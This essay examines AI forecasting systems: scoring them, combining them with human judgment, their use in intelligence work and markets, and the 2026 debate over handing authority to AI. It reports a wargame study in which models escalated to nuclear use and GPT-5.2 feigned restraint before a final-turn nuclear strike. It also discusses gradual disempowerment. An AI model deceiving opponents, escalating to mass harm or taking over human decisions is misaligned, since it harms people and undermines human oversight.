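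GPT-5.2 surprised opponents in a different way. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the last turn chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had forecast an all-out conventional effort for that turn, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's false alarms might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

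Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour when it should have checked whether the reasons for it still applied. A reputation for restraint is useful only if there are later turns, so it is not worth protecting on the last turn. Political forecasters face the same problem when a leader nears an election or the end of a truce, because a base rate from ordinary months may then be badly misleading.

Deadlines may not have caused the change in GPT-5.2's results. If they made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 0–4 and 6–2 would still occur about 6% of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

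Models used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. Opponents backed down after a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Human leaders have behaved very differently since 1945. But the game ended in victory or defeat, no real lives were at stake, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Some of a model's apparent personality may come from the role it was given.

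Small changes in the set-up may also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and cites evidence that models express different values in other languages. It also describes earlier work that compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. That work found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models.

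Unlike forecasting tournaments, games include an opponent who reacts and a record of what each side expected before it moved. They can show that a model is able to deceive, or that it trusts a reputation for too long, but not how often a real government would do the same, especially when models play only against other models trained on much the same writing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) gets closer to real cases by comparing eight models' moves in a crisis over Greenland with how governments acted in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015, though the models may have learned about those disputes in training. A more informative test would have AI systems and human experts forecast the next moves of human players in a new game, while the players try to mislead them both.

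## When should decision-makers rely on forecasts they cannot match?

A better forecast is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose evacuating embassy staff from a threatened capital would cost a government 1 and prevent a loss of 20 if an attack came. Evacuation is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) gives the same rule for investing in a project such as an experiment, which should go ahead if its chance of success is at least its cost divided by its payoff.

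If the government knows only that 4% of such threats end in an attack, it never evacuates, and its expected cost is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. The table shows what the government would gain from better forecasters, all perfectly calibrated.

| What the forecaster can tell | When the government evacuates | Expected cost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in every case | Never | 0.80 | 0.0384 |
| 3% in about half the cases, 4.9% in the rest | Never | 0.80 | 0.0383 |
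| 30% in a tenth of cases, about 1.1% in the rest | In a tenth of cases | 0.30 | 0.0309 |
| Exactly which threats are real | In 4% of cases | 0.04 | 0 |

The forecaster that picks out the 30% cases cuts the expected cost to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.011 × 20 = 0.3, although its Brier score is only 0.0075 better than the base rate's. The forecaster that separates 3% from 4.9% is worth nothing to this government, because both figures are below the 5% threshold for evacuating. Even a large gain in accuracy can be worthless. If the average risk were 50%, splitting the cases into 20% and 80% would improve the Brier score by 0.09, but the government should evacuate either way. A leaderboard therefore can't show which forecaster a particular ministry should pay for.

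The government doesn't need the exact probability, either. If the forecaster says 30% and the true chance is 15%, evacuating is still right. If the forecaster says 6% and the true chance is 4%, the government evacuates needlessly, but the expected loss is only 0.2 higher than from staying.

A minister who can't judge a forecaster should often still act on its warnings. Suppose evacuation is worthwhile once the risk of attack reaches about 5%, and a warning means a 30% risk if the forecaster has real insight and 4% if it has none. She should then evacuate if she thinks there is at least a 4% chance that it has insight. She needs much more trust in the forecaster to act on reassurance. If the usual risk were 8%, she would evacuate by default, and a forecast of 1% should change her mind only if she is at least 43% sure that the forecaster has insight. These figures assume that the precaution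 is cheap. Mobilising an army is expensive and may provoke the other side.

### Checking a forecaster that sees further than its users

A minister can keep score of a forecaster she can't match, just as someone who plays chess badly can still see who won. But small differences take a long time to show. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two forecasters' average Brier scores, she needs roughly

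*n* = (2.8 × *s* ÷ gap)²

independent questions, where *s* is the standard deviation, from one question to the next, of the difference between their scores. Using 2 instead of 2.8 would give her only about an even chance.

The results in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* imply that *s* was about 0.045 there. Mixing in language models' forecasts improved the existing ones by 0.0025 on 4,974 questions, which was clearly more than luck. A gain of 0.0023 on 1,173 later questions was inconclusive. The value of *s* was low because the study compared forecasts with adjusted versions of themselves. For two forecasters who are typically 10 points apart on events near 50%, it would be about 0.1. These are the numbers of questions needed:

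| True gap in Brier score | If *s* = 0.045 | If *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 160 | 780 |
| 0.005 | 640 | 3,100 |
| 0.0025 | 2,500 | 12,500 |

The record also has to cover the right type of question. In the same study, the models improved forecasts from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, by 0.0037. They improved forecasts from Polymarket, where traders bet real money, by only 0.0004, which could be luck. A ministry that split 2,500 resolved questions equally among ten subjects would have 250 on each, and could detect gaps no smaller than about 0.008.

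Forecasts used in rare, grave decisions can never be checked against enough cases. Suppose a forecaster gives each crisis in a series a 1% chance of turning into nuclear war, and a government wants to be 95% confident that the true figure is below 5%. It would have to see 59 such crises pass without a war, because if the true figure were 5%, the chance of that happening would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. At one crisis a decade, that would take nearly 600 years. Even if the 1% forecast were right, there would be only a 55% chance that all 59 would pass without a war. The best substitute is probably the forecaster's record on more common events that call for similar judgment, such as whether a border clash leads to more shooting within a month, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over.

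Decision-makers can test forecasts for logical consistency without waiting for outcomes, even when the forecasts are about 2040. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes several such tests, including whether the chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100%. One of its measures is based on arbitrage, meaning profit without risk. If a system gives a treaty a 40% chance and no treaty a 50% chance, a trader could buy a bet paying $1 on each outcome, for 40 and 50 cents, and be sure of making 10 cents. A system that fails such a test has made a mistake somewhere, though passing doesn't show that it understands the situation.

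When a forecasting system gives readable reasons, users can check individual steps. After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely the US rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would keep using a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness, and that the US doesn't track colds well enough to show whether they had halved. A user who couldn't make the forecast herself can still look up each of these claims. The claim about tracking may be more useful to the philanthropists than the 7%, because they could pay for better tracking.

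Harford warns that language models, like human experts, are good at justifying themselves plausibly, so good reasons can't make up for a bad record. Readers also have to look for what the reasons leave out. For example, the agent that forecast the Nigerian strike didn't mention the union's plan to meet again before deciding.

Another check is to ask a different forecaster. Preseen's system gave the question about colds a probability of 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave it 5% to 10%. Agreement among the three forecasters is reassuring only if they could easily have made different mistakes.

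### Shared errors

Suppose five allied governments each rely on their own analysts, who miss 30% of coming attacks. If the five teams' errors are independent, only 0.24% of attacks are missed by all of them, so one government can nearly always warn the others. If all five governments then switch to the same AI forecaster, which misses 10% of attacks, each is better informed, but 10% of attacks now surprise all five.

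Real analysts read the same newspapers and make many of the same mistakes, so the loss would be smaller than in this example. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites some evidence that the problem is real. In that research, AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of crowds, which depends on people's errors cancelling out.

How much averaging helps depends on how far forecasters share their errors. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

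*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*.

Averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 90% compared with a single forecast if the forecasters' errors are independent, but by only 36% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, no number of extra forecasters can reduce the variance by more than 40%. A ministry that buys forecasts from three companies may therefore gain little if all three build on the same language model and search the same web pages.

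Alexander sees prediction markets as a safeguard against bias in a company's AI system, whether or not a government imposed it, because a biased system should lose money to the others. That seems right for questions that resolve soon, as long as some traders use systems without the same bias, since otherwise nobody would bet against it.

People may not be a fully independent check on machines. Byun and Wilder found a positive correlation between the errors that people and language models made on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

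They also work out what this means for someone who doesn't know how good her AI adviser is. In a simple model with normally distributed errors, she can be certain of gaining from giving its advice a little weight if its errors are unrelated to hers, or tend to go the opposite way, provided its estimates have at least some minimum connection to the truth. If the errors tend to go the same way, her gain is certain only if

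*γ* < *δ* × the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise,

where *γ* is the largest covariance the two sets of errors might have, and *δ* is the smallest covariance the AI's estimates might have with the truth. If *δ* is 0.5 and 60% of the variation in her estimates is noise, *γ* has to be below 0.3. If only 20% is noise, it has to be below 0.1. Good analysts therefore have the most reason to be careful with an untested adviser. If she knew exactly how good the AI was, almost any new information in its forecasts would help her, which is a strong argument for keeping score before a crisis.

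### Do people improve on machine forecasts?

AI could improve people's forecasts even when it was the weaker forecaster. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) mentions a 2024 study in which language models used as assistants made people's forecasts 23% more accurate. Now that AI is often the stronger forecaster, the harder question is whether people make its forecasts better or worse.

A pilot study by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, suggests that how much a language model helps forecasters depends heavily on how they use it. Students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three on live Polymarket questions, and each person entered their own forecast. Some teams could consult a language model. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

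| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who had AI scored about 13.6 on average, barely better than people working without it and far worse than the AI on its own. Those who used it to confirm a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The few who argued with it beat every model in the study. They also scored higher than the others on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view.

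The two most interesting groups had only nine people each, so these results could easily change in a larger study. Ming sorted people by style afterwards, so the arguing may not have caused the accuracy. People on the same team also probably influenced one another. She also tried a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. With that model, the share of people who reasoned with the AI rose from 21% to 30%, but users hated the model and rated it about 1 or 2 out of 10.

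Giving people the casting vote also has mixed results. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, had a person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question separately, and brought in a second person if they disagreed. If each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, all independently, the procedure is right with probability

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

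Suppose two people and a machine decide by majority vote, and their errors are independent. If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the vote is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the vote is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two people too often outvote the machine when it is correct. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 84%, it does better alone.

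Berger and colleagues then applied the procedure to six existing sets of human and machine decisions, including two on geopolitical forecasting. On all six sets, it did better than a majority vote of three people, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but worse than the machine alone. Few of these people were expert forecasters, and a yes-or-no vote records forecasts of 55% and 95% as the same answer, so a team of superforecasters might do better. But the result fits an earlier review of many studies, cited by Berger and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

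One reason may be that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst starts at 50%, reads a report and moves to 70%. Her AI system, given the same report, also forecasts 70%. If she treats its forecast as new evidence, she multiplies her odds of 2.33 by another 2.33 and ends up at 84%, though the forecast adds no information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that when the overlap in information is large, this mistake can do more harm than the AI's advice does good. It is then best to use the person or the machine alone, whichever is better.

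Weaker forecasters can still improve a stronger forecast. The language models in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* improved forecasts that were more accurate than their own, and the same arithmetic applies when people are the weaker side. But a formula combined those forecasts using weights taken from past results, rather than a person deciding case by case when to overrule the stronger forecast. The models also made their forecasts without seeing the existing ones. When researchers showed them the existing forecasts, the models' contribution roughly halved, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Officials should probably write down their own forecasts before they look at the machine's, especially where they have information it lacks, such as what an ambassador heard in a private conversation.

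Officials may also benefit from making forecasts themselves. Harford compares forecasting to writing an essay, where someone who has a language model write it misses the thinking, however good the result. Scenario exercises are useful partly because they make experts and decision-makers work through a problem together. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. That doesn't show that ministers who forecast make better decisions. However, if nobody in a ministry forecast any more, its staff would also find it harder to notice when its forecasting system goes wrong.

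### An unwelcome forecast

Even people who admire AI forecasters may not believe them when it matters. Alexander asked two of them for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside what these systems are likely to be good at, and remained hopeful. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they really challenged his worldview.

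His reason has some merit. The systems have little track record on unprecedented events, and he points out that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But the question about colds in 2040 was also far outside the tested range, and there he treated the agreement between forecasters as a good sign. A user can avoid this inconsistency by deciding, before she sees a system's answers, which kinds of question she will trust it on.

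He could also have accepted the 1% chance and kept supporting the treaty, because the forecast doesn't measure how much a campaign would change that chance. If campaigning raised it from 0.5% to 1%, the campaign would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the treaty at more than 200 times the campaign's cost.

Too much trust may prove as common as too little. Alexander expects people to accept a figure like 11% more readily from a machine than from a human forecaster, because they are used to science fiction in which AI gives such figures. He also thinks AI forecasters have an advantage over prediction markets because they aren't after the user's money, though a system can have other incentives to influence what happens. Neither reason makes a forecast more accurate, so a ministry could trust a system long before its record justified it.

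### Advice and delegation

In the embassy example, the forecaster supplies the 30%. Someone else has to decide that an attack would be 20 times as bad as evacuating, which means deciding how much lives, money and looking weak matter. Being right about probabilities gives the forecaster no special authority over that decision. A government could set the 5% threshold itself and let a program order evacuations whenever the forecast passes it, which delegates the action but keeps the value judgment with people. If the program also sets the threshold, the government has delegated the value judgment as well.

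Decision-makers can go from taking a system's advice to delegating decisions to it without choosing to. A minister who has followed a system's advice 200 times, and who would have to explain herself if she ignored it and disaster followed, has little choice the next time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as machines replace human labour and thinking, even small, steady advances in AI can weaken people's influence over states and economies, including their influence through formal controls such as voting.

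In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they say, once AI prevents disasters better than anyone can, it would be irrational or even unethical not to let it. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide worse.

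Amodei has given a different argument for fully autonomous weapons, which is that they might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. The need to keep up with an opponent could lead a government to delegate before it had good evidence that its system was reliable.

Critics told Axios that handing decisions to AI would put society on a slippery slope to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). The writer Ruxandra Teslo doesn't see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would get to consent (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had told a Harvard audience in October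 that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take over, because people think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

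The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest, since the executives all say they oppose rule by AI and all sell systems that take over more work. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that AI already makes some decisions, for instance whenever it writes software for him. He thinks the companies know that a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that he doesn't consider worse is not building superintelligent AI.

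A few people defend a full handover to AI, on conditions. In a passage Teslo quotes, Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the aims they wanted, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned.

The comparison with cars is weakest on that point. Cars make huge numbers of trips, everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and a regulator can take a faulty model off the road. Decisions about war are few, and people disagree about what they should achieve. Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that no president has a tested record on nuclear crises either. But voters can remove a president, whereas a government that no longer knows how to make these decisions without its AI system may be unable to stop using it.

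## What would change in governments, intelligence agencies and markets?

The most immediate change is in price. An organisation that wants a panel of top human forecasters has to find a company that supplies them, settle exactly what the question means, and wait weeks for an answer that can cost tens of thousands of dollars. In mid-2026, FutureSearch's system answered Alexander's question about colds in five minutes for $8. In an interview whose transcript The Transcript Desk published, Dan Schwarz, the company's head, put the typical cost at a dollar or two, though a forecast can cost much more. At $2 each, 10,000 forecasts would cost as much as one $20,000 human panel, and a foreign ministry could update 1,000 forecasts every day for about $730,000 a year.

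Institutions now save superforecasters for a handful of very important questions. With AI, an official could also ask every day whether a port strike will delay a grain shipment, or how likely a deputy minister is to lose his job. Daily updates would let a ministry set alerts, for example whenever a forecast moves by ten points. But a system's answers vary a little from run to run even when there is no news. If that variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points, about 18 of the 1,000 forecasts will trigger an alert by chance each day. Averaging four runs per question would cut the false alerts to about one a year, but raise the annual bill to $2.9 million.

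Averaging won't remove an error that every run shares. FutureSearch has started storing its forecasts so that new ones can draw on old ones, which should make them more consistent but could also spread mistakes. Schwarz gives an example from 2026, when the US government used an export control to block access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable. He combined 33 smaller forecasts into a model of how the ban would end. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would get access back before foreigners did, but everyone got it back at once. He says he may just have been unlucky, but he suspects that all his scenarios shared one faulty assumption.

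### What changes in intelligence work

An intelligence agency sets questions, collects information, analyses it, warns of danger and briefs leaders. Cheap forecasts would affect each of these steps differently.

Somebody still has to choose the thousand questions. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued at the Harvard Kennedy School conference that researchers should start with what policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends a simple, formal way for policymakers to request forecasts. Such a system becomes much more useful when the answer arrives the same day. But a minister will usually ask something like "Is the regime stable?", and an analyst will have to turn it into a dozen questions whose answers can be checked against events.

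AI changes intelligence collection because it can process material that nobody had time to go through. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, has asked companies to develop an early-warning system for places that produce little data, with first trials in parts of Asia, Africa and South America. It aims to extend reliable predictions from five days ahead to two weeks. DARPA plans to transcribe local radio, much of it in languages that people rarely write, and feed the transcripts into a forecasting model that tracks events over time. The project is meant to find out whether radio contains enough early signs of conflict.

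An agency can also use forecasts to decide what to look for. Suppose a system puts the chance of a coup at 20%. Learning whether the army has been paid would move the estimate to either 35% or 5%, while learning more about the president's health would move it only to 22% or 18%. The agency should ask its sources about the army's pay. AI can't recruit those sources, and when anyone can buy good analysis of public information for $2, secrets make up more of what an agency has to offer.

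The CIA plans to give its staff AI "coworkers". Deputy director Michael Ellis said these would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends. He also said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). That may be hard to ensure, because key judgments are the conclusions of an intelligence report, and analysts who start from an AI draft will have seen the AI's conclusions before forming their own.

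Cheap AI forecasts could help most with warning, since a system can watch quiet places that no analyst is assigned to. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from a US think tank, notes that interest grew after reports that commercial AI systems had predicted events leading up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To judge those systems, we would also need to know how often they predicted invasions that didn't happen. Suppose a system checks 200 tense borders every month, catches 90% of attacks, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. If there is one attack a year, the system will produce about 24 false alarms in that time, and only about one warning in 28 will be real. Analysts would spend much of their time sorting the real warnings from the false ones.

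Leaders could question their briefings interactively instead of just reading a document. The Federation of American Scientists suggests dashboards that show the reasoning behind a forecast, why forecasters disagree and how the forecast has changed over time. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the Harvard conference that she wants predictions to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what happens next.

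### Why accuracy didn't bring adoption

US agencies have had access to good forecasts before and mostly ignored them. DARPA and IARPA launched a dozen forecasting programmes between 2008 and 2018, according to a Lawfare article co-written by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. One was the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Intelligence agencies circulated its training course to analysts, but *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) found nobody who knew of any attempt to put the tournament's forecasts into finished reports.

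IARPA also helped set up a prediction market on the agencies' classified network in 2010. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, trading points instead of money. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. The National Intelligence Council took over the market, then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a completed system wasn't a research agency's job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

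The market may also have been less impressive than its supporters believed. A 2018 study found it more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell*. The reports were in prose, so five analysts who hadn't written them had to infer the probabilities they implied. These analysts had already made their own forecasts on the same questions, which could have influenced how they read the reports. The reports' vague language therefore made it hard for the agencies to learn whether they needed the market.

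Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to make such projects last. The table's last column is a judgment about AI forecasters and doesn't come from the study.

| Obstacle | Share who raised it | Would AI forecasters remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and office politics | 60% | No, and they could make it worse |
| Leaders' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% | Partly, because leaders can ask their own questions and read the reasons |
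| Ignorance or doubt about accuracy | 48% | Mostly, if the systems keep a good public record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Yes |
| Methods that are hard to understand | 8% | Partly |

These shares are rough because the researchers found most interviewees through their own forecasting contacts and counted an obstacle if any one researcher thought an answer touched on it. But cost and convenience, where AI has improved most, were clearly not what held the earlier projects back.

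The market could hurt careers. It gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, and one interviewee thought mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes. Tetlock made a similar point at Harvard about well-known experts. If they give numbers, "the best they can do is tie", and they risk losing status. An AI forecaster would make this worse, because anyone could compare an analyst's judgment with a forecast that cost $2. An analyst who disagreed with the system and was wrong would have to justify the disagreement, so agreeing would be safer. If analysts did that, the agency would lose its independent check on the system.

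Leaders had their own reasons for being uninterested in forecasts. One interviewee said that most big foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, but the difference matters to a leader who would act only above 30%. Another complained that forecasting tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Most of those who blamed a lack of interest thought a senior "champion" could fix it, and one suggested putting crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief. Sixty per cent of interviewees would require analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement, though opponents thought this would become a formality.

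Secrecy also limits how agencies can use forecasting systems. Half of the 18 interviewees who had a view wanted forecasting platforms to be entirely unclassified, which makes it easier to recruit forecasters and share results, while three wanted them entirely classified. An agency's questions to a commercial AI forecaster can themselves be sensitive, because asking 40 questions about one airfield would reveal the agency's interest in it to the company. The agency would probably need to run the system on its own network, which would also let it use secret files.

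In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story says he thinks it is partly self-serving for forecasters to blame bureaucracy and ignorance for the limited use of forecasting. He notes that the few organisations that tried it internally have mostly given it up. The experience of private companies, which don't have the CIA's secrecy rules, supports him to some extent. About 20% of Google's employees placed bets on its first internal market, Prophit, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. It closed in 2011 after an attempt to launch it outside the company ran into trouble. Schwarz started a second market in 2020, which about 15,000 employees had used by late 2022, and he says it is still running.

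The US government's unclassified efforts have fared no better than the classified market. A public programme that began at Georgetown University and later moved to RAND has closed, after collecting 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. The British government has remained more interested. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considered Britain's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a possible model for the US. Ingber, in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, also describes Swedish and Japanese projects, though her guest runs the company that sells the software.

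### Official use in 2025 and 2026

AI has support from senior leaders, which the prediction market lacked. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expects AI co-workers in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. But an AI that can produce a report may not forecast well, and a poor forecast could do more harm in a fluent report than in a clumsy one.

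According to ExecutiveGov, IARPA's COSMIC programme aims to combine commercial satellite and other sensor data with public location data, and to build AI agents that can answer intelligence questions from them. In June 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced plans to buy a prototype called Project Strong. UK Defence Journal's *Britain set to award AI military decision support contract* (2026) reports that the prototype will bring intelligence together, generate courses of action and support human-controlled operations in areas such as cyber warfare. Generating courses of action is closer to strategy than to forecasting.

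Other official work is still at the idea stage. *How AI will reshape government analysis*, from the British Government Analysis Function, describes one scenario in which AI predicts the results of policies and analysts help ministers interpret the predictions, and another in which ministers query the systems themselves. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, suggest fitting forecasting into methods that US analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teams, in which staff argue the opponent's side. This threatens fewer careers than a rival system would, so agencies may be more likely to accept it.

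Most of these projects help officials read, draft or plan. DARPA's project is the most clearly focused on forecasting political events, and it is at an early stage. No government appears to have published a record of AI probabilities that its leaders used, scored against what happened.

### AI traders

Financial markets have fewer of these barriers, because traders can act on a better forecast without anyone's permission. In summer 2026, the founder of Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which bets on some shares and against others so that overall market moves cancel out. Alexander believes both claims, but his evidence is mostly what the founders told him.

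If the Kalshi story is true, luck is a poor explanation. A bettor who always pays fair prices doesn't gain on average, so no strategy gives her more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. But the profit may not have come from better forecasts. Schwarz says most AI systems making money on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, do it in other ways. These methods depend more on speed than on foresight. Some systems offer to buy and sell at slightly different prices and keep the difference. Others exploit gaps between prices, or trade on news before the price has moved.

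Luck could more easily explain the stock-market result. Suppose the yearly returns of market-neutral portfolios run by people with no skill have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About 5% of them would beat the average by at least 25 points, so if 40 such companies tried, two would probably get a result like this by chance, and the other 38 would not publicise theirs. FutureSearch did publish its rankings in August 2025, before the returns were known, so it could not have chosen the shares afterwards. Schwarz says the portfolio looked extremely good ten months later, but also that the company's profits on prediction markets fluctuate too much to be strong evidence. Better evidence comes from Metaculus's Market Pulse, a forecasting contest about finance, where Preseen's bot beat every human entrant.

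The profits are unlikely to last, whatever produced them. Preseen's founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. If an event has a 54% chance of happening and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents, a buyer's expected return is 8%. Once a rival's purchases have raised the price to 53 cents, the expected return is less than 2%. Often a trader can invest only a few thousand dollars before her own purchases raise the price enough to eliminate the expected profit.

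Competition will probably not remove every pricing error, since traders have to earn enough to pay for their research. But when the research costs $2, even a small error is worth correcting. Prices should therefore become more accurate as profits fall, and people who never trade can read those prices for free. Alexander expects human stock analysts to become obsolete if AI forecasting keeps improving, and businesses to ask an AI forecaster how much a new product will earn before they launch it.

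### Choosing between rival AI systems

Alexander thinks prediction markets will still be useful, even if an accurate AI forecaster is free, when AI systems disagree, perhaps because different governments have biased them in different ways. The biased systems should lose money to less biased ones. AI could also improve markets. Most questions attract too little money for a skilled person to spend a week on them, but hundreds of AI agents could bet on each one, including questions that ordinary users submit.

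Schwarz thinks a market in which AI systems bet against one another is a very inefficient way to produce a forecast. People need the prospect of profit before they will do research, whereas an AI system will do it when asked. Scoring every system on the same questions could also identify the best one without any betting.

He is probably right about how to produce forecasts, but markets have some advantages for judging them. Anyone can enter a system, even someone contest organisers have never heard of, and nobody has to trust organisers to choose the entrants fairly. But a market price gives the most weight to whoever bets the most money, and markets cover few of the questions a government cares about. They handle conditional questions badly, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met, and they can't settle a dispute about how immigration will affect a society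 over several decades. If a system makes money betting on elections and interest rates, that is some reason to trust it on those questions, but much less reason to trust it on the effects of a new policy.

### Would politicians and pundits become more careful?

Supporters of forecasting have long hoped that public probabilities would improve politics. If a respected forecaster gave a minister's plan a 15% chance of meeting its target, journalists could ask the minister what she knew that the forecaster didn't. A pundit who kept predicting disasters that the forecaster rated at 2% would soon have an embarrassing record.

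Five or ten years ago, Schwarz predicted that large, visible prediction markets on major political and economic questions would make people wiser and help governments make better decisions. The markets now exist, but he says, "I don't see any wisdom or better decisions coming out of all the gambling". He suggests that the markets may not have been prominent for long enough, only a year or so, for people to change their habits. He also points out that most users are trading and gambling, which doesn't teach humility the way writing down forecasts and reviewing mistakes does.

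Alexander is pessimistic about the near future too, because governments already adopt policies that hardly any honest expert supports, and an AI would be one more expert they may ignore. He sees intelligent people, including some who build or invest in chatbots, post claims online that a chatbot could quickly show to be false. He is more hopeful about the longer term. He thinks experts lost public trust through a few very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, so AI systems that made some very good calls over the next decade might slowly earn that trust.

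He also suggests that forecasts could let AI systems help people with political questions without taking sides. If a voter asked how to vote, a system could describe what would probably happen under each candidate and leave her to decide which future she prefers. This would require reliable causal forecasts, which AI systems have not yet shown they can make. Harford is uneasy that the world's most powerful companies would control the systems making such forecasts.

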